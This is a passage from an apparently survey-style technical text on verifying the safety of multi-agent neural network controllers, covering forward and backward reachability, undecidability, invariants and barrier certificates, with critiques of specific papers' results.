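| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | less than 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 394 | 287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

Bound propagation alone settled seven of the 30 cases, all within the first three steps. In those cases, the combined method was at least 50 times as fast as MILP alone. After that, the bounds helped the MILP solver less, and at step 10 the combined method was 3.5 to 4 times as fast for the three angles. Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement at larger steps as around an order of magnitude, which is more than these figures support. The combined method was about 160 times as fast as RNSVerify at step 5. It needed more than nine minutes for the tenth step on a workstation with a 16-core processor.

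In the second task, Simple Spread from the PettingZoo library, two or four agents move on a plane and try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks and can move in one of four directions or stay still. Its policy has two recurrent layers of eight units each. The agents may start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

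Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to a landmark. The agent is at a landmark when its horizontal and vertical distances to it add up to at most 0.1. The formula for each requirement has two nested time limits of up to nine steps, so it can refer to events up to 18 steps after the start. The run time grew almost exponentially with the time limit.

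The paper's reported verdicts contradict its printed formulas. It reports that the formula for reaching a landmark and staying there is true and the formula for returning repeatedly is false, but an agent that reaches a landmark in time and stays for the required period also satisfies the second formula. The text introduces the two requirements in the opposite order from the formulas, so a swap would explain the contradiction. In that case, the agent keeps returning to landmarks but does not always stay at one.

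Neither requirement concerns collisions, although avoiding them is part of the task. The experiment therefore shows that the method can analyse up to four small recurrent policies acting together, but not whether these agents can collide. The paper's other two tasks each have one agent and test its methods for questions without a time limit.

### Many agents and semidefinite programs

A MILP solver may have to consider very many cases, and each additional agent adds binary variables. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) avoids binary variables by describing the network with quadratic constraints. For example, a ReLU unit with input x and output y satisfies y = ReLU(x) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 all hold. The method uses such relations in a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must be negative semidefinite,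 the matrix equivalent of a number being at most zero. A solver can handle this program without splitting it into cases, but the result is an over-approximation of the reachable set.

To bound the next state in a given direction, the method finds a number h that no next state exceeds in that direction. It first describes the current box and the network with quadratic expressions that are never negative, then adds another expression that is positive exactly when the next state lies beyond h. If the first expressions can be weighted so that the whole sum is never positive, the added expression cannot be positive either, so no next state lies beyond h. The solver chooses the weights that give the smallest h. Repeating this for the upper and lower end of each coordinate gives a new box.

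The simplest way to apply this method to several agents is to stack their states into one list and treat them as a single system. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) uses this as its baseline. An agent's next state may depend only on that agent and a few neighbours, so the paper's own method solves a small semidefinite program for each agent, with the ranges of the agent and its neighbours as input. These programs can run in parallel.

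Gates and colleagues' main test is a line of vehicles in which each must keep a fixed distance from the one in front. A vehicle's state consists of its distance error, speed and acceleration, and its network uses information only from that vehicle and the one ahead. The networks have two hidden layers of 15 units. Gates and colleagues trained them to imitate model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, so these are not reinforcement learning policies. The table shows the computation times in seconds.

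| Vehicles | All vehicles stacked | One small program per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 75 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 563 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 3,637 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 41,025 | 20.8 |

With five vehicles, the stacked calculation took more than 11 hours, while the split one took 21 seconds. Gates and colleagues report that both gave the same bounds. This is plausible because both calculations store a box after each step, and a distant vehicle's range does not affect a vehicle that never reacts to it directly. Changes still travel down the line, one vehicle per step.

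The saving from splitting depends on how many neighbours each agent has. In Simple Spread, every agent observes all the others, so each small program would need the ranges of all agents as input. The two robots on the line are each other's only neighbours, so splitting would leave out only the other robot's network.

The choice of coordinates also affects accuracy. Gates and colleagues store the distance error between neighbouring vehicles, so the computed range shows directly how close two vehicles can get. A box that stored each vehicle's position instead would lose the link between neighbouring positions, making the computed distance between them less accurate.

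Gates and colleagues computed reachable sets for nine vehicles over half a second of driving, in five steps of 0.1 seconds. They repeated the calculation with an error of up to 1% in the equations of motion, which produced larger sets. Because the error enters these equations in a simple way, they only needed to include the extreme cases in the same program. A second example had four connected areas of a power network, smaller neural networks of two layers with ten units each, and three steps of one second. In both examples, they compared the computed sets with simulated runs but did not test a specific safety requirement.

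The method also requires linear equations of motion, though it allows limits on the control signal. It works well for vehicles that follow each other in a line, because small initial differences stay small. Agents that swerve left or right to avoid each other are harder to analyze, because any convex set that contains both routes also contains the space between them.

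## Why do some methods work backward from the collision?

Forward analysis with convex sets often cannot certify agents that may pass each other on either side, because the sets also cover the space between the two routes. Backward analysis can avoid this problem because few or no states lead to a collision under a good policy.

### A robot that can pass on either side

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) demonstrates the problem with two agents on a plane. One stands still at the origin and the other steers around it. In simulation, the moving agent never hit the stationary one. The paper then merged both controllers into one system, as Gates and colleagues do, and computed convex forward sets. These sets overlapped the stationary agent, so the calculation could not rule out a collision.

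The steering policy comes from *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022), which tested it with a fixed obstacle. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained to imitate a formula that pushes the robot up if it is above the obstacle's centre line and down if it is below. Forward analysis worked well when all the starting positions were above the line. When they lay on both sides of it, the forward sets grew until they covered the obstacle. Backward analysis proved these starts safe over the same nine steps. It took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the failed forward calculation.

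Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces helped with the two robots in the previous section, but it rarely helps here. Suppose a robot starts at a height between −0.1 and 0.1. It later passes the obstacle at a height of 1.5 if it started above 0, and at −1.5 if it started below. Any piece with heights on both sides of 0, however thin, still produces a range from −1.5 to 1.5. Rober and colleagues point out that the cut would have to follow the policy's decision boundary perfectly, which may be difficult.

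The formula also has a flaw that a collision check does not reveal. A robot exactly on the centre line gets no push to either side, and it slows to a halt two units before the obstacle's centre, without colliding or ever getting past.

### States that lead into a collision

The backprojection set of a target contains the states from which the given policies lead into the target in one step. For the two robots on the line, the target is the set of gaps below 0.5, and the gap after one step is g − 2u(g). There are three cases:

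- If g is at most 1, neither robot moves, so the new gap is below 0.5 only if g already was.
- If g is between 1 and 2, the new gap is 2 − g, which is below 0.5 if g is above 1.5.
- If g is 2 or more, the new gap is g − 2, which is below 0.5 if g is below 2.5.

The backprojection set therefore consists of the gaps below 0.5 and the gaps between 1.5 and 2.5. Repeating the calculation with this set as the target adds the gaps between 3.5 and 4.5, which agrees with the earlier finding that starts from 4 to 4.5 end in a collision. Each further step adds another band, 2 higher than the last. The forward calculation covered only starts from 4 to 5, while the backward one identifies dangerous starting gaps of any size.

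Two other sets are easy to confuse with this one. The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted action would cause a collision. It does not depend on the policies, so it is particularly useful when the controller is a black box or does not exist yet, according to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). A much smaller set contains the states from which no actions can prevent a collision. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses this smaller set to analyse pairs of agents. The table compares the three sets for robots that may each advance by any amount from 0 to 1.

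| States from which | Gaps |
|---|---|
| some actions would cause a collision in the next step | below 2.5 |
| the given policies cause a collision in the next step | below 0.5, and 1.5 to 2.5 |
| no actions can prevent a collision | below 0.5 |

The robots could stand still at gaps between 1.5 and 2.5, so the policies are to blame for these collisions.

When disturbances affect how agents move, there are two kinds of backprojection set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes states that may reach the target from states that must. For example, if each robot moves between 90% and 110% of its intended step, a gap of 2.6 shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8, so the robots may collide. A gap of 2.2 shrinks to at most 0.4, so they must collide. A safety check uses an over-approximation to include every state that may reach the unsafe set. A check that agents reach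 a goal uses an under-approximation to include only states that must reach it.

For systems without neural networks, switching from forward to backward analysis is relatively simple. A network generally cannot run in reverse, because different inputs can produce the same output. If a ReLU unit outputs 0, for example, its input could have been 0 or any negative number. Rober and colleagues get around this in three steps:

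1. They ignore the policy and compute a box that contains the backreachable set.
2. They use linear bound propagation to limit the actions that the network can take inside this box.
3. They compute the smallest box that contains every state from which an action within those limits leads into the target.

The resulting box contains the whole backprojection set, although the program only ever passes limits forward through the network.

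### Why relative positions are used

The backward calculation has a fixed target when the obstacle is fixed, but two moving agents can collide anywhere. For almost any position of one agent, some position of the other leads to a collision. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that a backprojection set computed in ordinary coordinates would cover the whole state space.

Their method, ReBAR, uses the relative position p, the second agent's position minus the first's, so the collision set is a fixed region around p = 0. In their main test, each agent has a radius of 0.5, and the collision set is the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1. The gap g plays the same role for the two robots on the line.

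The policies still receive the agents' actual states, so the relative position alone may not determine the agents' actions. A relative position belongs to the relative backprojection set if at least one joint state with that relative position leads to a collision.

### One optimisation problem for each side

ReBAR encloses the relative backprojection set in a convex polygon. It computes each side, or facet, separately:

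1. Choose a direction, written as a vector a.
2. Among all joint states that lead to a collision in one step, find the smallest value of a·p, which measures how far p lies in that direction. Call this value b.
3. Keep only the half-plane a·p ≥ b. It contains every relative position in the backprojection set.
4. Repeat this for the other directions and take the intersection of the half-planes.

The second step is a MILP whose constraints describe both networks and the agents' motion, and require the next relative position to lie in the collision set. The solver searches for starting states that satisfy these constraints, so it does not need to invert the networks. Extra variables represent errors in the measured states. The result is the tightest possible polygon for the chosen directions, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

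The polygon proves the agents safe if it lies inside the collision set, because then only agents that are already colliding can collide in the next step. On the line there are two directions, which give the smallest and largest dangerous gaps, 0 and 2.5. This range does not fit inside the collision set, so certification fails. The failure is correct, because gaps between 1.5 and 2.5 do lead to collisions.

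The range also includes the harmless gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, so convex sets can cause false alarms in backward analysis too. It is no smaller than the range computed without the policies, because the two robots take the most dangerous actions possible at gaps just below 2.5.

A more cautious rule, in which each robot advances by (g − 1)/2, again with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, would pass the test. From a gap between 1 and 3, the two steps leave a gap of exactly 1, and from a larger gap they leave more than 1. Only gaps below 0.5 lead to gaps below 0.5, so the backprojection set equals the collision set.

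### How one step can cover all later steps

ReBAR's basic calculation covers a single step, but passing the test rules out collisions at every later step. Dong and colleagues prove this by induction. If two agents are not colliding now, their relative position lies outside the collision set, and so outside the polygon inside it. The polygon contains every relative position that can lead to a collision in one step, so the agents will not be colliding at the next step either. The same argument applies to every step after that.

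The proof assumes that the agents stay in the region the MILPs cover. Suppose an analyst examined the original two robots only for gaps between 2.6 and 5. None of these gaps leads to a collision in one step, so the backprojection set there is empty and the test passes. But robots that start 4.2 apart are 2.2 apart after one step, which is outside the region, and they collide on the next step. The guarantee therefore requires a separate argument that the system cannot leave the region.

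The proof also covers the agents' positions only at whole steps. In Dong and colleagues' main test, each agent can move by up to 1 in each coordinate per step, so the relative position could change from (−1.1, 0.5) to (0, 1.1) in one step. Both points are outside the collision set. But if the agents move at constant velocity, their centres are only 0.97 apart halfway through the step, which is less than the sum of their radii.

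### Unsafe regions in imitation-trained policies

Dong and colleagues' main test used two agents trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard collision-avoidance rule. The agents trained on a million examples with positions from a 10-by-10 square. The first agent's goal was at (9, 5) and the second's was at (5, 9). After training, the mean squared difference between the networks' outputs and the rule's was 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03 when the largest speed in each direction is 1.

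ReBAR did not certify these policies. The test allowed an error of up to 0.5 in each measured coordinate, and the polygon extended beyond the collision set. The dangerous region lay mainly where the second agent was to the lower right of the first. This makes sense because the second agent's goal is to the upper left of the first agent's goal, so the agents have to get past each other.

Dong and colleagues also ran two million random simulations to find dangerous relative positions. The polygon enclosed all of these positions and some additional area, and they say it included unsafe cases that the sampling had missed. Some of the additional area may be safe, because the polygon is an over-approximation. But each MILP solution is a specific joint state that leads to a collision in one step, up to numerical tolerance, so every side of the polygon touches at least one dangerous relative position.

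Computing the polygon took about 11 seconds on a desktop computer. The researchers repeated the test with agents that control their acceleration instead of their velocity. They report that this version took 9.7 seconds, but not whether the agents passed.

### Checking safety while the agents move

Policies that fail the test may still be safe in many situations, so the agents can use the polygon as a warning system. At each step, they know their positions only to within some error, which gives a set of possible relative positions. A small linear program checks whether this set overlaps the polygon. If they don't overlap, the agents cannot collide in the next step. The check takes only about 1.4 milliseconds because the program contains no neural networks.

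Dong and colleagues give two examples that show why this check is better than a simple distance limit. In one, the second agent is between 1.5 and 5 to the right of the first and up to 2 below it. In the other, it is between 1.5 and 3.5 to the left and up to 2 above. The agents may be equally close in both cases, but the check warns of a collision only in the first, which is also the only case where collisions occurred in simulations.

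One step may give too little warning, so the researchers also computed polygons for up to five steps, each time using the previous polygon as the new target. This can add false alarms, because the new target may include safe states. On the line, the first range is 0 to 2.5, so the second is 0 to 4.5. The second range includes a gap of 3, even though robots starting there stop safely at a gap of 1.

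Rober and colleagues measured how much such errors can grow in a single-agent test. Their network had two layers of five units and imitated model predictive control. By the last step, the computed box had about 23 times the area of the smallest box around the true set. A refined method, which required each state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to the target, reduced that ratio to 3.7. It took 3.4 seconds to run, compared with 1.3 for the original method.

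### Checking many agents in pairs

ReBAR-MA extends the method to more agents by checking every pair separately. If every pair passes, agents that start without a collision will never collide, again provided that the system stays in the region under analysis. The MILP for a pair includes only the networks of those two agents. Because their policies receive the joint state, the MILP lets the other agents' states take any value in the region, so the result for each pair holds whatever the other agents do there.

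Combining pairs in this way does not work when the agents can still choose their actions. Choi and colleagues, who combine multi-agent reinforcement learning with a program that corrects unsafe actions, explain that an agent may be able to avoid a second agent by turning left and a third by turning right, but be unable to avoid both. Researchers call this a leaky corner, because each pair is safe by itself but the three agents together are not. A frozen policy determines a single action for each input, so an agent cannot be counted as turning left in one check and right in another.

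Dong and colleagues measured run times for 2 to 10 agents whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units. The networks imitated the steering formula of Rober and colleagues, and the researchers did not train the agents to avoid each other.

| Agents | Pairs | Seconds per pair | Milliseconds per pair for the check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 202 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 218 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 265 | 1.6 |
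| 8 | 28 | 251 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 322 | 1.6 |

The time per pair rises only moderately, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents would take about four hours on one computer, or just over five minutes if each pair ran on its own computer. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible for ten agents, but it doesn't show that the calculation can certify ten agents trained to cooperate.

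None of these policies was trained with reinforcement learning. ReBAR does not depend on how the networks were trained, but it requires linear equations of motion and networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Larger networks also give the solver more binary variables to handle.

### What relative position leaves out

Two agents can be 2 units apart while approaching each other or while moving away. ReBAR's polygon includes only their relative position, so ReBAR must treat both cases as dangerous if either can lead to a collision.

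This matters most for agents with momentum. Two agents just outside the collision set may be approaching too fast to avoid a collision under any policy. If the region under analysis includes such states, the polygon extends beyond the collision set and no policy can pass the test. An analyst would have to exclude these speeds and then prove that the agents never reach them.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) keeps the velocities in a backward analysis of two aircraft. One aircraft follows turn commands from 45 neural networks, and the other flies straight. The networks are a compressed version of a large table of commands computed by dynamic programming, so they do not come from reinforcement learning.

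Bak and Tran round the aircraft's positions, speeds and heading before passing them to a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so they can run the network on each one. They divide into small sets all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each set, they compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the command that leads to that set. They repeat this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range.

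A path found this way could be a result of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur in the original system. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors and immediate turns. With stricter limits on the first aircraft's speed, they could prove safety only for the version of the system that rounds its inputs.

### Newer backward methods

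ReBAR does not yet seem to have a direct successor for several agents, and newer research has mainly improved backward analysis for single systems. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) had already extended the approach of Rober and colleagues to nonlinear motion. *The FABRIC Strategy* makes such calculations faster and more precise. It computes a box around the backprojection set, then repeats the calculation using only the states in that box, until the box stops shrinking much. On a car model, it took less time than the 2022 method and produced sets with less than a fortieth of the volume, partly because the 2022 method often ran into the time limit.

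*The FABRIC Strategy* also combines both directions. It computes most of the steps forward from the starting states and the last few backward from the unsafe set, then checks whether the resulting sets overlap. For example, if two robots start between 4.6 and 5 apart, the gap after one step is between 2.6 and 3. One step backward from a collision shows that the robots could collide in the next step only if the gap is between 0 and 2.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the robots are safe for two steps.

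The researchers tested this on three single systems with policies that imitate model predictive control. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest networks.

| System | Forward only, both requirements | Combined, avoiding unsafe states | Combined, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft orientation | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

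A single forward run checks both requirements, while the combined method needs one run for each. For both requirements together, it was almost four times as fast on the car but took about twice as long on the aircraft.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines backward analysis with forward analysis and random tests to check controllers that work from images. The method divides the starting states into cells and tries to determine whether each cell is safe using any of the three. The random tests take the least computation and find most of the failures.

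*BernBRS* (2026) extends backward analysis to networks whose units compute polynomials instead of ReLU. In one test, a network is used in place of a physics simulator. The computed bounds are certain for that network, but only experiments support applying them to the simulator.

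## Can agents be shown to stay safe for all time?

Most of the calculations so far cover a fixed number of steps, and a result for k steps doesn't show whether step k + 1 is safe. Suppose the two original robots start 100.2 apart. The gap shrinks by 2 at each step, so after 49 steps it is 2.2, and a check of 49 steps correctly finds no collision. At the next step the gap is 0.2 and the robots collide. Checking more steps doesn't solve the problem, because for every k, robots that start 2k + 2.2 apart first collide at step k + 1.

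### Why no program can settle every case

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem without a time limit is undecidable in general. Their proof uses a system with one agent, which observes the whole state and whose action becomes the next state, so the closed loop just runs the agent's recurrent network repeatedly. Earlier work had shown that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A program that could always determine whether the network's first output ever exceeds a given threshold could therefore also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which is the halting problem and is known to be undecidable.

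This result doesn't require the network to have memory, because the environment can store the information instead. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves undecidability for ReLU networks without memory. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is 0, and the last line stops the machine. The halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

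The system's state is three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. At each step, the network computes the next three numbers and the environment stores them. The machine stops exactly when the system reaches a state where p is the last line. The network needs only six hidden layers, and the system has a single starting state.

To know which instruction to carry out, the network must test whether p equals a given line number ℓ. One formula that does this is

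ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

It equals 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. The values in between don't matter, because line numbers are always whole. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for agents without memory fails on a similar detail. That proof relies on building a function with a sudden jump from ReLU units, which can only produce continuous functions.

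The same construction works with three agents if each observes all three numbers and sets one of them, so having several agents doesn't make the problem easier.

Unsafe systems are easier to recognise than safe ones. For a class of environments that includes linear laws of motion with several modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a program can detect every unsafe system. It computes the states reachable after one step, then two, and so on, and stops when it finds an unsafe state. If the system is safe, the program runs forever. No program can confirm every safe system in this class, because running it alongside the first program would decide whether any given system is safe, and that problem is undecidable. Every sound method for proving permanent safety must therefore fail on some safe systems in the class.

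### Sets that the agents never leave

Many particular systems still have a simple safety proof based on an invariant, which is a set of joint states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If an invariant contains every allowed start and no unsafe state, the agents stay safe forever. ReBAR's proof in the previous section used the set of all non-colliding positions as its invariant.

The two original robots collide because each one closes the whole distance that separates them from a gap of 1. Halving the slope of their rule repairs this:

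u(g) = max(0, min(1, (g − 1)/2))

From a gap between 1 and 3, the robots now reduce the gap to exactly 1, each covering half the distance. From a larger gap, they advance by 2 in total, which leaves more than 1. A gap of at least 1 therefore always stays at least 1, so the set of these gaps is an invariant, and it contains no collisions. This proves permanent safety for every start in the set, including 100.2.

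Which set is an invariant depends on the details of the system. If each robot moves between 90% and 110% of its intended step, a gap of 3 can shrink to 0.8, so the set of gaps of at least 1 is no longer an invariant, but the set of gaps of at least 0.8 is. From a gap g between 1 and 3, the smallest possible new gap is g − 1.1(g − 1) = 1.1 − 0.1g, which is never below 0.8. Larger gaps shrink by at most 2.2, and at gaps of 1 or less the robots stand still. The repaired robots are therefore safe even with unreliable wheels.

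A system may be safe but have only invariants that are hard to represent. Under the original rule, robots that start with a gap between 4.5 and 5 move to a gap between 2.5 and 3, then to one between 0.5 and 1, where they stop. These three ranges together form an invariant without collisions. But any single range that covers all three also contains a gap of 2.2, from which the robots collide, so a program that can store only one range cannot prove these starts safe.

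### Smallest and largest invariants

Hosseini and colleagues run two searches for an invariant side by side. The search for the smallest invariant is the forward computation from the first section, which ends when a step adds nothing new. If the repaired robots start with a gap between 4 and 5, the gap is between 2 and 3 after the first step, exactly 1 after the second, and still 1 after the third, so the search ends there.

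The search for the largest invariant begins with all possible joint states, including unsafe ones, and applies the policies to all of them at once. After t steps, the resulting set contains every state the system can be in at step t or later, wherever it began. If this set contains no unsafe state, the agents can fail only before step t, so the program checks those earlier steps from the actual initial states.

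This second search doesn't work for the repaired robots. If the gap starts anywhere from 0 to 5, its range shrinks to 0 to 3, then to 0 to 1, and stays there. That range still contains collisions because robots that have collided stand still. If the lower limit of 0 is dropped from their rule, the robots back away from each other when they are too close. Every gap from 0 to 3 then leads to a gap of 1, so after one step the range is 1 to 3 and contains no collisions. The search for the largest invariant thus suits systems that recover from bad states.

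The algorithm as printed tests the states from step 1 onwards but not the starting states. If robots start 0.2 apart, which is already a collision, and then back away, it would return "true". The paper's theory requires the starting states to be safe, so testing them first would fix this.

Either search can prove safety without exact sets, because a larger set also works if it is safe and the agents never leave it. Bound propagation can therefore give positive answers, but a definite negative answer requires the exact method.

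### Balancing a pole forever

Hosseini and colleagues tested these searches on Cart Pole, a task from the Gymnasium library in which a single agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They trained three recurrent policies with deep Q-learning. They required that the pole never lean beyond a given angle and the cart never move more than 1 unit from the centre. The searches covered up to nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

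| Largest angle allowed | One layer of 16 units | One layer of 32 units | Two layers of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5° | violated, 2.7 s | proved, 41 s | proved, 9.8 s |
| 6° | violated, 2.3 s | time limit reached | proved, 5.3 s |
| 9° | violated, 2.0 s | no invariant found, 7,571 s | proved, 9.3 s |
| 18° | violated, 2.3 s | time limit reached | proved, 11.7 s |

On these figures, a search of one to three steps can be enough to prove that a small recurrent policy keeps a pole balanced forever. But some of the results are hard to reconcile with the method as printed. A pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees also never leans more than 6, 9 or 18, so the first proof for the policy with 32 units should also prove the other three cases. The smallest invariant doesn't depend on the angle limit, so the program should have found the same one for each limit in about the same time.

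For the two-layer policy, three of the four proofs rely on a largest invariant found at the first step. At that step, the algorithm printed in the paper tests the whole state space, which includes carts up to 4.8 from the centre, although the permitted distance is 1. The program must therefore have used a smaller state space or a different test. The verdicts may still be correct, but the paper's description isn't enough to confirm them.

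### Loops that never reach the goal

Permanent safety doesn't guarantee progress. Whenever the repaired robots start at least 1 apart, they stop at a gap of exactly 1, so they can never complete the parcel handover from the third section, which requires a gap of at most 0.9. From a start of 4.2, the gaps are 4.2, 2.2, 1, 1 and so on. The state at step 3 is the same as at step 2, which proves that the robots are stuck in a loop. If the policies are recurrent, the proof also requires their hidden states to repeat.

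The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print for finding such loops contains an error. It begins with the allowed starting states that do not meet the goal and computes their successors step by step, discarding every state that meets the goal. If the sets for two different times share a state, it reports that there is a loop and that the agents may never reach the goal. But different runs may have reached the shared state at those two times, without any run forming a loop.

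In a simple counterexample, the state is a single number x that decreases by 1 at each step. Runs start with x between 0 and 1, and the goal is x ≤ −5. After one step, x lies between −1 and 0. This range overlaps the starting range at 0, so the algorithm reports a loop. The overlap occurs because the run that starts at 1 reaches 0, where another run starts. No run repeats a state, since x always decreases, and every run reaches the goal within six steps.

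The error also affects the two robots. Suppose the repaired pair starts between 2 and 5 apart and has to reach a gap of 1 or less. All runs succeed within two steps. But starting gaps above 3 lead to gaps between 1 and 3, which overlap the starting range, so the algorithm again reports a loop. The printed test is reliable if there is only one starting state and nothing unpredictable happens, because each set then contains a single state.

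The version in the conference proceedings contains the same test. The text correctly defines a loop as a single path that returns to an earlier state, but the proof assumes that a state found in two sets must occur twice on one path. Requiring a single path to repeat a state fixes the problem. The paper's MILP already has a copy of the variables for each step, so an analyst can ensure that any solution is a real loop by adding the condition that the state and the hidden states at step t equal those at an earlier step.

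The paper's second unbounded-time experiment relies on this search for its negative verdicts. A single agent must swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. Hosseini and colleagues trained three recurrent policies and asked whether the pendulum is certain to eventually reach 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% of its full height. They report that the smallest policy, with one layer of 10 units, did worst. For the policy with two layers of 10 units, three of the four searches timed out. A verdict that the pendulum may never reach the target height is sound only if the program looked for a loop on a single run.

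Agents can also fail forever without repeating a state. If each robot advanced by (g − 1)/4, the distance to a gap of 1 would halve at every step but never become 0. A loop search would never find this failure, but an invariant can prove it, because a gap above 1 always leads to another gap above 1.

### Barrier certificates

An invariant can be too complicated to describe as a list of ranges. A barrier certificate describes it with a function h that assigns a number to every joint state. For agents that act in steps, h must satisfy three conditions:

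- h(x) ≥ 0 for every allowed start x.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0 for every successor x′ of x.

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 then form an invariant set that contains no unsafe states. For the repaired robots, h(g) = g − 1 meets all three conditions for starting gaps of at least 1. For the original robots it fails because h drops from 1.2 at a gap of 2.2 to −0.8 one step later. This failure does not prove that the agents are unsafe, since another function might work.

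For systems that move continuously, a common version of the third condition limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. The rate at which h may fall shrinks to 0 as h approaches 0, so h is at least h(0)e^(−γt) at time t and never becomes negative.

A control barrier function meets a weaker requirement. In every relevant state, some permitted action must satisfy the condition, but the policy need not choose it. The function g − 1 meets this requirement even for the original robots, because they could stand still, but their frozen policies make them move and collide. A control barrier function therefore helps only if an additional program corrects the agents' unsafe actions. Without one, an analyst certifying frozen policies must check the condition for the actions the policies actually take.

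### Why a learned certificate needs its own proof

Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult, so researchers train a neural network to represent h, sampling many states and penalising the network wherever it violates a condition. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, stress that this training alone does not produce a certificate, because the conditions must hold everywhere, not just at the sampled states.

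Checking a certificate only at sampled gaps can miss a collision. For example, a trained version of the repaired policy might move each robot forward by 0.9 instead of about 0.5 when the gap is between 2 and 2.001, which would leave a gap of about 0.2. A check of h(g) = g − 1 at 1,000 random gaps between 1 and 5 would miss this flaw 78% of the time. A verifier therefore has to cover the whole range, using the methods for neural networks from the earlier sections. It has to analyse the certificate network as well as the policies, but only over one step, because the third condition covers all later steps.

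A single function of the joint state of several agents would need a very large network, so researchers give each agent its own function, which depends on its state and those of its neighbours. According to Bhave and Khound, two well-known methods of this kind reuse one network for all agents, and the newer one, GCBF+, has a proof that any function meeting its conditions guarantees safety for any number of agents. But neither method verifies that the trained network meets the conditions, so the evidence that the network keeps agents safe is experimental.

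### Certificates that cover cooperation

The most direct attempt to close this gap comes from Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. Each agent i has a function hᵢ that depends on its own state and on a limited number of nearby agents. The functions must satisfy

rate of change of hᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ hⱼ

where the sum covers agent i and its current neighbours, and the constants μᵢⱼ for the neighbours are not negative. If all the functions are at least 0 and hᵢ has just fallen to 0, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. Zhou and colleagues prove that the agents then never leave the set in which every hᵢ is at least 0.

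Safe agents may still never reach their targets, so each agent also has a second function, Vᵢ, which is 0 at its target and positive everywhere else. A similar condition links the rates at which these functions fall, so that all agents approach their targets exponentially fast. For the repaired robots, g − 1 could serve as this function if the target is a gap of 1. Such a function can be used to prove that agents arrive even when no fixed number of steps is enough for every starting state.

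The method trains the policies and both kinds of certificate together:

1. Train initial policies by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller.
2. Train the certificate functions and adjust the policies to satisfy the conditions.
3. Search for a state that violates a condition, using a verifier for neural networks.
4. If there is one, add it to the training data and repeat.

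The verifier allows for errors in the model of the agents' motion. To handle larger systems, Zhou and colleagues reuse policies and certificates from a small system in a large one whose parts have the same structure. They report that the approach certified both safety and arrival in simulations of coordinating robots and vehicle platoons. These guarantees apply to the adjusted policies. If a designer wants to keep frozen policies, only the certificates can change, and a suitable certificate may not exist or may be too hard to find.

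Reusing a certificate can also fail if its inputs leave out something that affects the motion. Bhave and Khound study a single vehicle that uses the same learned function for every stationary obstacle, with inputs measured relative to the obstacle. In one example, an aircraft can thrust only in the direction it is pointing. It can brake with its engine when approaching an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut its thrust and let gravity slow it down. A function that receives the obstacle's distance and the aircraft's speed, but not the obstacle's direction, gives the same output in both cases when the distance and speed are the same. In their tests, such a function led the aircraft into obstacles.

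Bhave and Khound prove that a function verified for one obstacle is valid for every obstacle if its inputs determine how those inputs change, apart from an uncertainty with a known range. The guarantee lasts only while the vehicle stays in the verified region, and it assumes that one action can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once. They checked their own learned functions only on samples, so they call the result a statistical estimate and not a proof.

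## What can sampling and simplified models show when exact analysis is too costly?

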